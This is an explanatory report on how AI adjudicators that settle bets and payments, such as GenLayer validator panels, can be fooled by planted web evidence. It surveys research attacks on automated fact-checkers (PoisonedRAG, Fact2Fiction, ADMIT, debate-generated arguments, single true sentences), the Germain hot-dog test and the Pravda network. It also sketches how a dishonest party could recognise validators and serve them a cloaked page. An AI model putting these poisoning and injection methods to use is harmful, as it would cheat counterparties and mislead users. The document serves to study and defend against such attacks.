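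The second protection is to restrict the model's inputs and outputs. GenLayer's *Prompt Injection*, last updated in June 2026, advises authors to write the prompt themselves, take as little free text from users as possible and permit only the outputs the contract needs. It also suggests human review for critical decisions. Its advice on inputs covers what users submit but does not mention text in a fetched page, which the page's owner can change at any time. Restricting the output to true or false would prevent an erroneous larger payment, but a dishonest translator could still be paid if the model wrongly returned "true".

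The third protection is "greyboxing", in which each validator alters the prompt in its own way before its model reads it. The company's post on safety describes paraphrasing the text, breaking words into different tokens and flagging passages to which a model assigns a low probability. GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation* also describes switching models between requests and randomising their settings. The built-in text filters only remove invisible characters, tidy the spacing and convert unusual forms of letters into standard ones.

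Greyboxing would probably disrupt a string of odd characters that an attacker had tuned to one model, because small changes can spoil it. It is less likely to stop a command in ordinary English, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the command's meaning. A looser paraphrase might lose the command, but it might also turn "eight of twelve chapters" into "most chapters". If the page contains no command but lists twelve chapters when the translator has delivered eight, a faithful paraphrase would repeat the false claim.

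GenLayer makes each operator responsible for greyboxing because attackers can study the bundled settings. How well the defence works therefore depends on how much work the operators put in, which a publisher can't easily find out before signing.

In describing these protections, GenLayer explains why they should work but gives no test results. The most relevant independent evidence comes from other systems, where Kota and others found that different models often make the same mistakes. That weakens the case for using a variety of models, though it does not measure how often one injected command would fool a GenLayer panel. GenLayer also points out that a successful attack on the models could drain a contract's funds without compromising the contract itself, in which case the publisher would still lose the $2,000.

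### What an appeal can repair

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. When jurors decide independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict if each juror is right more than half the time, and less likely to if each is wrong more than half the time.

The table gives the chance that a majority accepts a false claim when validators repeat the task. The larger panels roughly double in size, as GenLayer's do, with an odd number of validators to avoid ties.

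| Panel | Page fools each validator 20% of the time | Page fools each validator 60% of the time | Page fools every validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 68% | 100% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 75% | 100% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 83% | 100% |

Appeals work very well in the first column, where a few models have misread a page that most read correctly. In the second, an appeal makes the false verdict more likely to stand. In the last column, the page lists twelve chapters, but the translator has delivered eight. Every model reads the page correctly, so adding models doesn't change the verdict. The first two columns assume that the models make errors independently. By the formula Kohli used, and with the correlations Kota measured, even 1,000 models would count as fewer than two independent votes.

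Appeals are also useful against someone who buys a place on the panel. An attacker with a 20 percent chance of filling each seat would hold a majority on about 5.8 percent of five-member panels but only 0.1 percent of 21-member ones. To become a validator, an operator must stake at least 42,000 GEN, the network's token. The operator's weight in the draw is

$$\text{weight} = (0.6\,S + 0.4\,D)^{0.5},$$

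where $S$ is the operator's own stake and $D$ is what other people have delegated to it. Because of the square root, doubling the stake raises the weight by only 41 percent, which GenLayer says prevents large holders from dominating. However, a large holder can get around this by splitting up. Someone with 4.2 million GEN who ran 100 validators of 42,000 each would have ten times the total weight of a single validator with the same stake, at the expense of running 100 computers.

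The losing party has to notice the false verdict in time to appeal and think the appeal is worth the money. With a hypothetical bond of $500, and ignoring fees and the reward, the publisher would need more than a 20 percent chance of recovering the $2,000 for an appeal to be worthwhile. A publisher who expects the next panel to read the same false page has no reason to appeal.

Payments to ordinary wallets wait until the appeal period ends, but a contract's author can let it pay another GenLayer contract as soon as the first panel agrees. GenLayer warns that an appeal cannot recall the message that makes such a payment, and that rerunning the case may send it again, up to about six times. The network also offers a paid option to have all validators vote at once, which skips the appeal period. A translator with a convincing false page might pay for this because the publisher would have no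 time to object.

### Different pages for different visitors

Each validator requests the page separately, so a website can send them different versions. Even on honest sites, GenLayer warns authors, timestamps, counters and stored copies can differ between requests. It recommends comparing only the parts that should stay the same.

A dishonest translator could use this to send the validators a page with twelve chapters while the publisher sees the true page with eight. The server would have to recognise the validators, which may not be difficult. The translator could create a few harmless contracts that read a page on the same server, then record which internet addresses visited it. A burst of requests just after the claim for payment would also help identify the validators. This is an inference from how GenLayer fetches pages, not an account of an actual attack.

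The panel would then be unanimous. If the publisher appealed, the server could send the new validators the same false page. The publisher could save a copy of the true page, but a contract that reads only one web address would ignore it. Validators would be harder to recognise if they fetched pages from changing IP addresses.

If the publisher hosted the page instead, it could try to avoid paying by showing the finished list to some validators and an unfinished one to others. Honest validators would disagree, one leader after another would fail, and the result might be Undetermined. GenLayer tells contract authors to decide in advance what happens then. If the contract returns the money to the publisher, the publisher avoids paying without a false verdict.

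If validators compare only their yes-or-no answers, a site that serves them different pages is harder to detect, because their answers can still match. Comparing the full text would expose the difference, but a changing advertisement could then block a legitimate payment.

Pages can also change between the first vote and the appeal. GenLayer fixes the contract's clock at the time of the original transaction, so every validator calculates with the same date, but a new web request returns the current version of the page. A second reading would have helped with the war map of Myrnohrad, where the red patch was gone by the next morning. It would hurt an honest translator if the publisher hosted the page and, after losing, deleted four chapters from the list before appealing.

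When validators can't access the evidence themselves, GenLayer recommends signed statements or cryptographic fingerprints. If both parties agreed on a saved copy and recorded its fingerprint, every validator could confirm that it was reading the same text. The fingerprint would match even if the copy contained the false list, so the publisher would have to check the chapters before agreeing to it.

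### Test networks and the Internet Court

GenLayer's roadmap lists three test networks to run before the main one. Asimov tests whether the system stays stable under load. Bradbury, which the company announced in January 2026, tests how the models and validators behave. Clarke is to be the release candidate, and the final security audits start only once it is running. The company says it has run its own simulations of malicious participants.

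The documentation lists Asimov, Bradbury and two simulators, but no main network. Developers get GEN free from a "faucet", so a thief has little to gain there. Even a long period without thefts on such a network would be weak evidence of safety, since anyone who found a profitable attack would do better to save it for the main network.

According to the roadmap, some projects already use the hosted simulator, "a fully simulated centralized version of GenLayer", in production. Their users depend on whoever runs it. These projects may show whether the models give sensible answers, but they can't show whether independent validators would resist bribery or catch a dishonest leader.

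The project's most visible application is Internet Court, a system for disputes between AI agents. According to Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), a March listing of the software as an add-on for agents, its agreements are on Base Sepolia, another test network. If both parties agree on the outcome, the contract settles at once. Otherwise, they submit evidence, and a GenLayer panel rules for one party or returns "undetermined". The listing showed four installations.

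In July, The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reported the launch of Internet Court as an open standard. The GenLayer Foundation leads the group behind the standard, which includes the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. The companies' support shows commercial interest in automated arbitration, but it doesn't show how many disputes the system has settled or how much money depended on them.

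## Planted evidence in tests of automated fact-checkers

The tests on past Polymarket and Kalshi questions involved no deception, but researchers have repeatedly tested attacks on automated fact-checkers. These systems take a claim, search for evidence and return a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted", usually with written reasons. An AI adjudicator does much the same, but its verdict also decides who gets paid.

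### Splitting a claim into questions

The simplest fact-checker searches for the claim itself and gives the results to a language model. The PoisonedRAG attack works well on such systems. The attacker has a model write several texts supporting a wrong answer, and adds the wording of the claim to each so that a search will find it. According to *PoisonedRAG* (2024), planting five texts per question in a database of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90 percent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the attack works only when the search retrieves more planted texts than correct ones.

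Newer fact-checkers can run several searches on a claim. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel et al., 2024) describes a system in which the model plans its own searches, reads up to three pages for each, summarises them and then decides. If the evidence is insufficient, it searches again, for up to three rounds. Finally, it writes a report with links. InFact, which won a fact-checking competition in 2024, first lists sub-questions, then searches separately for the answer to each.

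*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how splitting a claim into smaller questions weakens the PoisonedRAG attack. Its example is a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG would plant texts in which Connery's friends confirm the letter. But a system that splits up the claim also searches for who first published the story. The planted texts don't cover that question, so the search returns genuine pages, which trace the letter to a satirical website called Scoopertino.

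InFact and DEFAME are only partly protected against planted evidence. When there were 8 planted texts for every 100 genuine ones, the PoisonedRAG attack reversed 45.3 percent of InFact's verdicts and 42.4 percent of DEFAME's, compared with 57.4 percent of a simple fact-checker's.

### An attack that asks the same questions

Fact2Fiction, the attack He and colleagues designed, imitates the fact-checker. The attacker first submits a claim to the fact-checker and saves the verdict and the reasons. One model then splits the claim into up to ten questions that the fact-checker will probably generate, and chooses false answers that are consistent with each other. It also decides how many texts to plant for each question and predicts the fact-checker's searches. Another model writes the texts, of at most 30 words each, and attaches a predicted search to every one.

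The researchers started with 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. For each system, they kept only the claims it judged correctly without planted texts, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim came with a database of genuine search results, about 823 on average. They added planted texts equal to between 0.1 and 16 percent of that number, so a poison rate of 1 percent means about eight texts.

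The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each attack reversed, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. A bare assertion repeats a false claim or states that a true claim is false.

| Attack | DEFAME, 1% rate | InFact, 1% rate | DEFAME, 8% rate | InFact, 8% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 17.8 | 14.6 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Injected command | 19.3 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 13.9 |
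| Plain false evidence | 24.5 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 35.8 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 46.0 | 63.6 | 59.9 |

Fact2Fiction also needed fewer planted texts than PoisonedRAG, which required about 130 per claim (a rate of 16 percent) to match what Fact2Fiction achieved with about 16 on DEFAME and about eight on InFact.

Some attackers don't need a full reversal. For example, a GenLayer customer whose contract refunds the money when the panel can't agree only needs to prevent agreement. At the 1 percent rate, Fact2Fiction made 55.8 percent of DEFAME's verdicts and 65.3 percent of InFact's wrong in some way, including verdicts of "not enough evidence".

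In the main test, both the attacker and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. When the researchers ran DEFAME on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead, Fact2Fiction's success at the 1 percent rate fell to about 25 percent, only three or four percentage points above PoisonedRAG's. At the 8 percent rate it was still about 46 percent. Attackers can also use better models, and when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the false texts against GPT-4o mini, success at the 1 percent rate rose to 50.9 percent. All these models are much older than the judges on Delphi, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would work there.

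The researchers also inserted the planted texts directly into the database. DEFAME normally reads the top results from Google, but in this test it retrieved the five items closest in meaning to each search. A text that contained the predicted search was therefore very likely to be retrieved, and about eight planted texts among more than 800 genuine ones made up 65 percent of what DEFAME retrieved. On the open web, an attacker would first have to get a page into real search results. If that worked half the time, a success rate of 42.4 percent would fall to 21.2 percent, which would still be profitable, before expenses, for someone buying contracts at 10 cents.

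### False evidence and injected commands

The injected commands told the model which verdict to give. They did little better than bare assertions, and planting eight times as many hardly changed the result. He and colleagues attribute this to retrieval, where a search by meaning will tend to miss commands because they do not resemble evidence.

That explains only part of the difference. Commands made up 43 percent of the items that DEFAME retrieved at the 1 percent rate, yet about four in five of its verdicts did not reverse, so the model must often have read a command without obeying it. On InFact, plain false evidence took up slightly more of the retrieved material than commands did (20.5 percent against 16.4) but reversed twice as many verdicts. A model can ignore a command and still check a claim, but checking the claim requires it to weigh statements about it, and false ones can mislead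 it.

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider gap between planted commands and false evidence. The researchers planted five texts for each claim and let GPT-4o read ten. Commands produced the attacker's verdict on 5 to 11 percent of claims, depending on the subject, while the researchers' own false evidence did so on 59 to 82 percent.

The ranking does not hold for every fact-checker, even with newer models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave several fact-checkers three documents on each of 638 claims and replaced one, two or all three with planted ones. The fact-checkers chose among six labels, such as "mostly true", and the best was right 53.9 percent of the time without an attack. On average, the most harmful planted documents were genuine articles in which the attacker had altered a decisive name, figure or date. Commands were the least harmful on average,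 but not when GPT-5.4 read the documents and judged the claim directly. Its accuracy fell from 50.2 percent to 7.5 percent when two of the three documents contained commands, and to between 26 and 33 percent when two contained false evidence.

The same model did much better inside STEEL, a fact-checker that assesses evidence in stages and keeps the raw documents out of the final decision. STEEL's accuracy was still 53.3 percent when two of the three documents contained commands, but it fell to 17.1 percent when two were altered articles.

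Wang and colleagues' results are also evidence against splitting up claims as a general defence. With GPT-5.4, SAFE, a fact-checker that breaks a claim into single facts, scored 49.2 percent on clean documents and 16.8 percent when one of the three documents was an altered article. The score for direct judgement fell only from 50.2 to 38.7 percent. Some of these errors were near misses, such as "mostly true" for "true", but SAFE also lost much more than direct judgement on a score that gives partial credit for near misses. Splitting up a claim helps when the planted text addresses only the main claim, but an altered article can address the smaller questions too. A fact-checker that examines one fact at a time may also be less likely to notice that the article conflicts with the rest of the evidence.

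### What published reasons give away

Fact-checkers publish their reasons so that readers can check the verdict. The Fact2Fiction attack uses those reasons to write false answers that contradict them and to plant more texts on the questions that mattered most to the verdict. Its developers measured how much each use contributed by running the attack without it.

| Version of the attack | DEFAME, 1% rate | InFact, 1% rate | DEFAME, 8% rate | InFact, 8% rate |
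|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4 | 46.0 | 63.6 | 59.9 |
| Without contradicting the reasons | 40.9 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 53.3 |
| Without favouring important questions | 34.6 | 33.6 | 59.6 | 56.9 |

The largest difference, 12.4 percentage points on InFact at the 1 percent rate, came from knowing where to plant the texts. An attacker with eight texts and ten questions cannot cover every question, so it helps to know which points decided the verdict. This matters less with 66 texts, which are enough to cover every question. Contradicting the reasons added only 1.5 to 2.6 points at the lower rate. The researchers never removed both uses of the reasons together, so the reasons could help an attacker by more than 12.4 points in total.

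In the invented bet on rain in Los Angeles, the larger bettor held 20,000 contracts. Raising the chance of success by 12.4 percentage points would add $2,480 to that bettor's expected payout, about five times the cost of planting the pages.

An adjudicator's reasons help an attacker only if they appear before the decision the attacker wants to influence. Delphi's test version displayed the model's output when the market settled, which was too late to affect that market. UMA's bot posts its recommendations on X while people are still making the real proposals. On GenLayer, an appeal sends validators back to the same page, so the loser of the first vote could edit that page in response to any published reasons. Reasons from one market can also guide an attack on a later one, since Polymarket often offers the same question with several deadlines, as it did with Myrnohrad.

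Keeping the judge's reasons secret until the payment is final would hurt honest losers, who need them to decide whether a dispute is worth the bond. Secrecy would also achieve little on a platform that publishes its model and prompt, because an attacker could run the judge privately and read its reasons. As a compromise, the platform could give the parties the reasons at the start of the dispute period and decide the dispute on a saved copy of the evidence, so that new pages could not affect it.

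Hiding the fact-checker's reasons would not stop ADMIT, an attack designed by Wu and colleagues that never queries the fact-checker it targets. ADMIT collects real evidence from the web against the false verdict the attacker wants, gives this evidence to a substitute fact-checker, and rewrites a planted text up to 50 times until the substitute accepts it. The researchers prepared the texts against GPT-4o and then tested them on 11 models, including GPT-4o. With five planted texts per claim, the average success rate was 86 percent when the models read five texts and 75 percent when they read ten. The planted texts could make up everything the models read when they read five texts, but at most half when they read ten.

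In one of ADMIT's successes, the false claim was that Amsterdam is not the Dutch capital. The substitute fact-checker rejected flat denials, but accepted the claim after reading a text that called Amsterdam the constitutional capital and The Hague the capital in practice. The fact-checker could then accept the genuine evidence and still reach the wrong verdict.

The ADMIT attack succeeded most often on claims that the model was unsure about. It succeeded on 52 percent of a set of general-knowledge claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly both from memory and from genuine documents, and on 98 percent of another set for which GPT-4o had answered "not enough information" both times. Prediction markets often concern events too recent to be in a model's training data, and a niche market may have little genuine evidence to retrieve.

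### Rewording, clustering and detection

He and colleagues tested two defences at the 1 percent rate and examined the likely effect of a third. One defence was to reword the claim before checking it, in case the planted texts depended on the original wording. Another was to sort the retrieved texts into two groups by meaning and discard a group whose members were unusually similar, because PoisonedRAG's texts tend to resemble each other.

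| Target and attack | No defence | Reworded claim | Similar texts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 34.2 | 10.0 |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 39.4 | 26.0 |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8 | 35.4 | 13.9 |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0 | 39.4 | 26.6 |

Discarding similar texts worked much better than rewording, although Fact2Fiction still reversed about a quarter of the verdicts. Its texts vary more than PoisonedRAG's because they answer different questions. With the filter, the share of DEFAME's verdicts that went wrong without reversing rose from 13.4 to 21.2 percent under Fact2Fiction, perhaps because the filter also removed genuine evidence. It could likewise discard honest news reports of the same football score, since they would look unusually similar.

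The third defence uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's wording is to a language model. High perplexity can reveal a string of odd characters or a command in the middle of an article. The perplexity of Fact2Fiction's texts largely overlapped with that of genuine evidence, so any cut-off strict enough to catch most of them would also reject many genuine documents. The paper shows this overlap as a pair of curves and gives no detection rate.

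Wu and colleagues report detection rates for ADMIT. A fake-news classifier flagged 53 of 2,000 planted texts and two of 2,000 genuine ones. The best general anomaly detector tested told planted from genuine texts correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both methods rely on wording, so they cannot detect a false figure in a well-written sentence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, considers existing defences insufficient against single planted documents and against manipulation of the retrieval step.

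These tests used only text, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real fact-checkers can also consider the publisher and date, which might expose many forgeries. But an attacker can fake signs of reliability too. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) presents three versions of the same false claim, ranging from an unsupported personal post to an official-looking page with ratings, certifications and reports.

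### Planted arguments with nothing to oppose them

*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates close to 100 percent for an attack that stages a debate between two models, one defending the true verdict and the other the false one. Over four rounds, each model chooses whether to appeal mainly to logic, emotion or authority, and learns which appeals work against its opponent. The attacker then plants the false side's closing statement. If it fails to persuade the target, the attacker rewrites it once and tries again.

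The attack succeeded 98.8 percent of the time when the open model Qwen3-32B served as the debaters, the judge and the target. On four smaller open models, it succeeded 88 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers tried known-answer detection, which checks whether a text diverts the model from a simple task whose answer the defender knows. This can reveal an injected command, but the attack uses an argument, which contains no such command, and the method blocked none of 800 attacks on Qwen. Of the 24 failures in 1,600 attempts, 11 occurred because the debating model refused to argue for an obvious falsehood about health.

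However, the target saw only the claim and the planted text, with no genuine evidence, so the test was much easier for the attacker than the one DEFAME and InFact faced. In an audit of 487 attempts, the researchers estimated that Qwen would have given the attacker's verdict in 23.5 percent of cases even without the planted text. Excluding these cases hardly changed the success rate, so the planted arguments did persuade the model. How well they would work against a competing news report is still unknown. The result applies most directly to an adjudicator that reads a single source, such as the translator's project page in the GenLayer example.

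In the same experiment, screening by another language model cut ADMIT's success on the four smaller models from more than 80 percent to between 0 and 1.5 percent. A screening model can therefore catch some texts that Wu and colleagues' statistical detectors missed. But the screen caught none of the texts from the debates, so a page that passed could still be deceptive.

### One true sentence

A planted sentence can mislead a model without containing anything false. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer medical questions from research abstracts and to judge whether pieces of computer code were secure. Their attack targets a step in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the right answer. It adds one accurate sentence that makes this step seem weaker than it is, and leaves all the original evidence in place.

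In one example, a model correctly found a security flaw that let outsiders insert code into a web page. The attacker then added a true but irrelevant note that a different operation, writing data to memory, stayed within its limits. The model changed its verdict to "safe", with a stated confidence of 98 percent.

The same could happen on a prediction market. Suppose the question is whether a company will announce a new phone by Friday, and it does so on Thursday. A planted page might accurately state that the phone will not go on sale until next month. The rule covers only the announcement, but a model could take the later sale date as a reason to answer No.

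Hu and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 families. For each question that a model had answered correctly, the attacker could try up to ten sentences, one at a time. At least one sentence changed the model's answer on an average of 54.9 percent of these questions for the proprietary models and 80.0 percent for the open ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most accurate model on the medical questions, changed 47.6 percent of its correct medical answers and 42.9 percent of its correct answers about code. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without testing it on the target, those figures fell to 26.8 percent for medicine and 20.5 percent for code.

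Some of this effect comes from instability in the model's answers. In a smaller test on GPT-5.6 Luna with three attempts per question, the attack changed 46.0 percent of correct answers, but even a neutral restatement of the evidence changed 19.5 percent. The attacker also knew the right answer and could place the sentence beside the evidence without relying on a search engine to retrieve it. Neither task was fact-checking on the web, so the percentages may not apply to a prediction market.

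A check for false statements would miss most of these attacks. The researchers had a model look for unsupported statements and try to identify the added sentence. Among the added sentences that had succeeded, 83.1 percent of those about medicine and 90.9 percent of those about code passed both checks. Punishing the person responsible could also be hard because the planted sentence would be true, and the judge in the Mango Markets case found insufficient evidence of falsity.

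Discussion among several models made their answers less accurate. Hu and colleagues formed teams of three different models, all of which read the added sentence, and arranged the sample so that half the teams started with the right answer. After discussion, 23.7 percent of the teams that started right had switched to a wrong answer, while 4.7 percent of those that started wrong had switched to the right one. The overall error rate rose from 50.0 to 59.5 percent. The models could compare their interpretations of the evidence, but none had an independent source.

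## Pages planted on the live web to change AI answers

In most of the laboratory tests, researchers put their false texts directly into the material the fact-checker read. Someone attacking a deployed system has to publish a page, and the attack works only if a search engine indexes the page, the model's search selects it, and the model bases its answer on it. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page that met all three conditions within a day.

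### The hot-dog champion

Lily Ray, an expert in getting pages to the top of search results, told Germain that one blog post could change what AI tools told people. He describes his test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first, ahead of some real reporters who had agreed to be named and some invented ones. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that he claimed to have eaten seven and a half hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist, and that the effort took about 20 minutes.

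Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, copied Germain's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude had rejected the page as unreliable or hadn't found it yet, in which case it might still repeat the claim later.

Germain's test was easy because hardly anybody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the page had no competition. Its title also closely matched the question people would ask. A bettor could match a page's title to a prediction market's question in the same way, because the exact question is public while trading is open.

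The companies told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later asked Google again, and the AI Overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, named Germain but traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. By then the BBC had published his story, so both systems could read a true account, and their better answers don't prove that either company had fixed the general weakness. Germain had also planted a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for them after the BBC story came out, Google's AI Overview still listed his invented officers.

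Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, published a page naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI tool she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He thinks the main reason was that several pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. If he is right, debunking a planted page can help it in the search rankings, and the first person to write about a subject has an advantage over anyone who writes later. An honest trader who publishes a single correction might therefore also fail to change the AI's answer.

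### Companies that rank themselves first

Businesses already use the method to make money. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44 percent of cases it cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. He also found AI answers that described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects, and others that relied on press releases to recommend hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and firms selling gold retirement accounts.

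Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or vanish from the results. The policy also bans hiding text, buying expired domains to exploit their old reputation, and "cloaking", which means showing a search engine one page and human visitors another. A dishonest translator could similarly show GenLayer's validators a different page from the one people see. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cautions that Google has often introduced spam rules well before it had systems to enforce them at scale.

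Even if Google enforced its rules quickly, they would deter a company more than a bettor. A clinic wants search traffic for years and would suffer if Google dropped its website, whereas a bettor needs the page to survive only until the verdict and afterwards loses only a cheap web address. For the bettor, removal from Google therefore adds almost nothing to the punishment $F$ in the condition for a profitable attack, $pG > C + qF$. Google's rules also don't apply to other search engines, such as the one Kota's system used.

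### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a much larger attempt to fill the web with pages, consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles a year in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Hardly anyone reads the articles, with one of the English-language sites averaging 955 visitors a month, and NewsGuard concluded that the network was writing for search engines and AI models instead of people.

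To measure the effect, the company chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and tested ten chatbots on each claim with three kinds of prompt. In the "innocent" prompt, it asked whether the claim was true. In the "leading" prompt, it treated the claim as true. In the "malign" prompt, it tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 percent of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22 percent and did neither in 18.22 percent. They linked to Pravda articles in 56 answers.

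NewsGuard's overall rate combines three kinds of question, and an adjudicator's question is closest to the innocent kind. One neutrally worded example was "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" The claim came from a staged video, and four of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact, citing Pravda articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the rate and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers, but only four used them to support the claim.

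The newest and by far the largest audit is Greene and Shapiro's study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which they summarise in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Their system automatically wrote 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses from five leading models. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives even when the question came from its propaganda, and the rate was lower for the ordinary questions. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

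| Audit | Chatbots or models | Answers | Agreed with the false claim or narrative | Linked to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | 34% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 | nearly 90,000 | under 10% | occasionally |

The two 2025 audits found Pravda pages in chatbots' answers at similar rates, 12 and 8 percent, but differed far more on how often the chatbots repeated false claims. Much of that larger gap probably comes from the malign prompts and the scoring, since NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful. Such a warning is useful to a reader, but an adjudicator that has to return Yes or No can't include one when it decides a payment.

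Greene and Shapiro's evidence on how often the public encounters this propaganda is the best available, and it is reassuring. They also found that the models' ranking depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. But the Pravda sites mostly copy existing propaganda, whereas a bettor would tailor pages to one question that a particular model will answer on a known date.

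### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Researchers first used the term about search engines. A search on such a topic still returns results, and if the only pages with the relevant names and details are false, the model has little else to read.

They chose their prompts to test this. Three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had refuted. The other ten were narrower. Five came from NewsGuard, and five closely followed stories found only on Pravda sites, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from these ten prompts. Nearly all were from Microsoft's Copilot, which answered the ten prompts 80 times, so it must have linked to a Pravda site in roughly 40 percent of those answers, compared with 8 percent of answers overall.

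The researchers conclude that ordinary users will seldom see such answers, because someone has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail. Prediction market questions are always specific, because the rules need exact names, dates and thresholds. A dishonest market creator on Delphi could also choose a subject that nobody covers and write a question about it.

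Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and deliberate manipulation as competing explanations, though they accept that people can create voids on purpose. For an adjudicator, a data void makes manipulation easier. If a subject has only two genuine pages, eight planted ones could fill the rest of the ten that Kota's system reads. At Germain's pace, writing those eight would take less than three hours.

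Small companies often have little written about them on the web except their own publicity. Traders might bet on whether a software firm with 12 employees will release a product by Friday. The firm's website could be the only source, and the person who updates it could hold contracts on the outcome. Local events have a similar problem if at most one newspaper sends a reporter. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that the accuracy of six commercial chatbots on emerging news differed substantially between regions, so a question that a model handles well in one country may be much riskier in another.

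Even for a famous subject, there can be little reliable information online in the first few hours after an event. Waiting for better reports should help, but it doesn't always. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about false online claims, both before and after it published articles on them.

In a data void, the right answer is often that nobody can tell, but chatbots have become less willing to say so. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers ten leading chatbots' answers about false claims in the news generally, not just those from the Pravda network. The chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the time in August 2024, but never did a year later, after adopting live web search. With web search, they gave more false answers, up from 18 to 35 percent, but also more good ones, up from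 51 to 65 percent. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots and ten claims, the false share was a little over 28 percent.

These figures support Kota's suggestion of letting models abstain when the evidence is thin.

### When both sides manipulate

Several parties may plant competing pages. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr showed on Bing and Perplexity that a seller could word a web page so that an AI search engine promoted its product and discredited competing ones. They argued that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by manipulating the search engine, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had.

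Suppose 100 people a day ask an AI search engine which camera to buy, and two makers compete for them. The invented numbers below are each maker's daily sales.

| | B stays honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| **A manipulates** | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

If B is honest, A sells 70 cameras rather than 50 by manipulating. If B manipulates, A sells 40 rather than 20 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both manipulate and sell 40 each. The other 20 shoppers get confused or useless advice and buy elsewhere.

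A bet differs because the total payout is fixed, so one side's loss is the other's gain. In this example, a market has 10,000 contracts on each side and pays the winners $10,000 in total. The true answer is No, and planting pages costs either side $500. The No side might publish the same true report under several names to make it look better confirmed. The chances of a correct verdict are again invented, and the returns are each side's expected payout minus the cost of its pages, without subtracting what it paid for its contracts.

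| Who plants pages | Chance of a correct No | Yes side's return | No side's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Yes side only | 50% | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| No side only | 99% | $100 | $9,400 |
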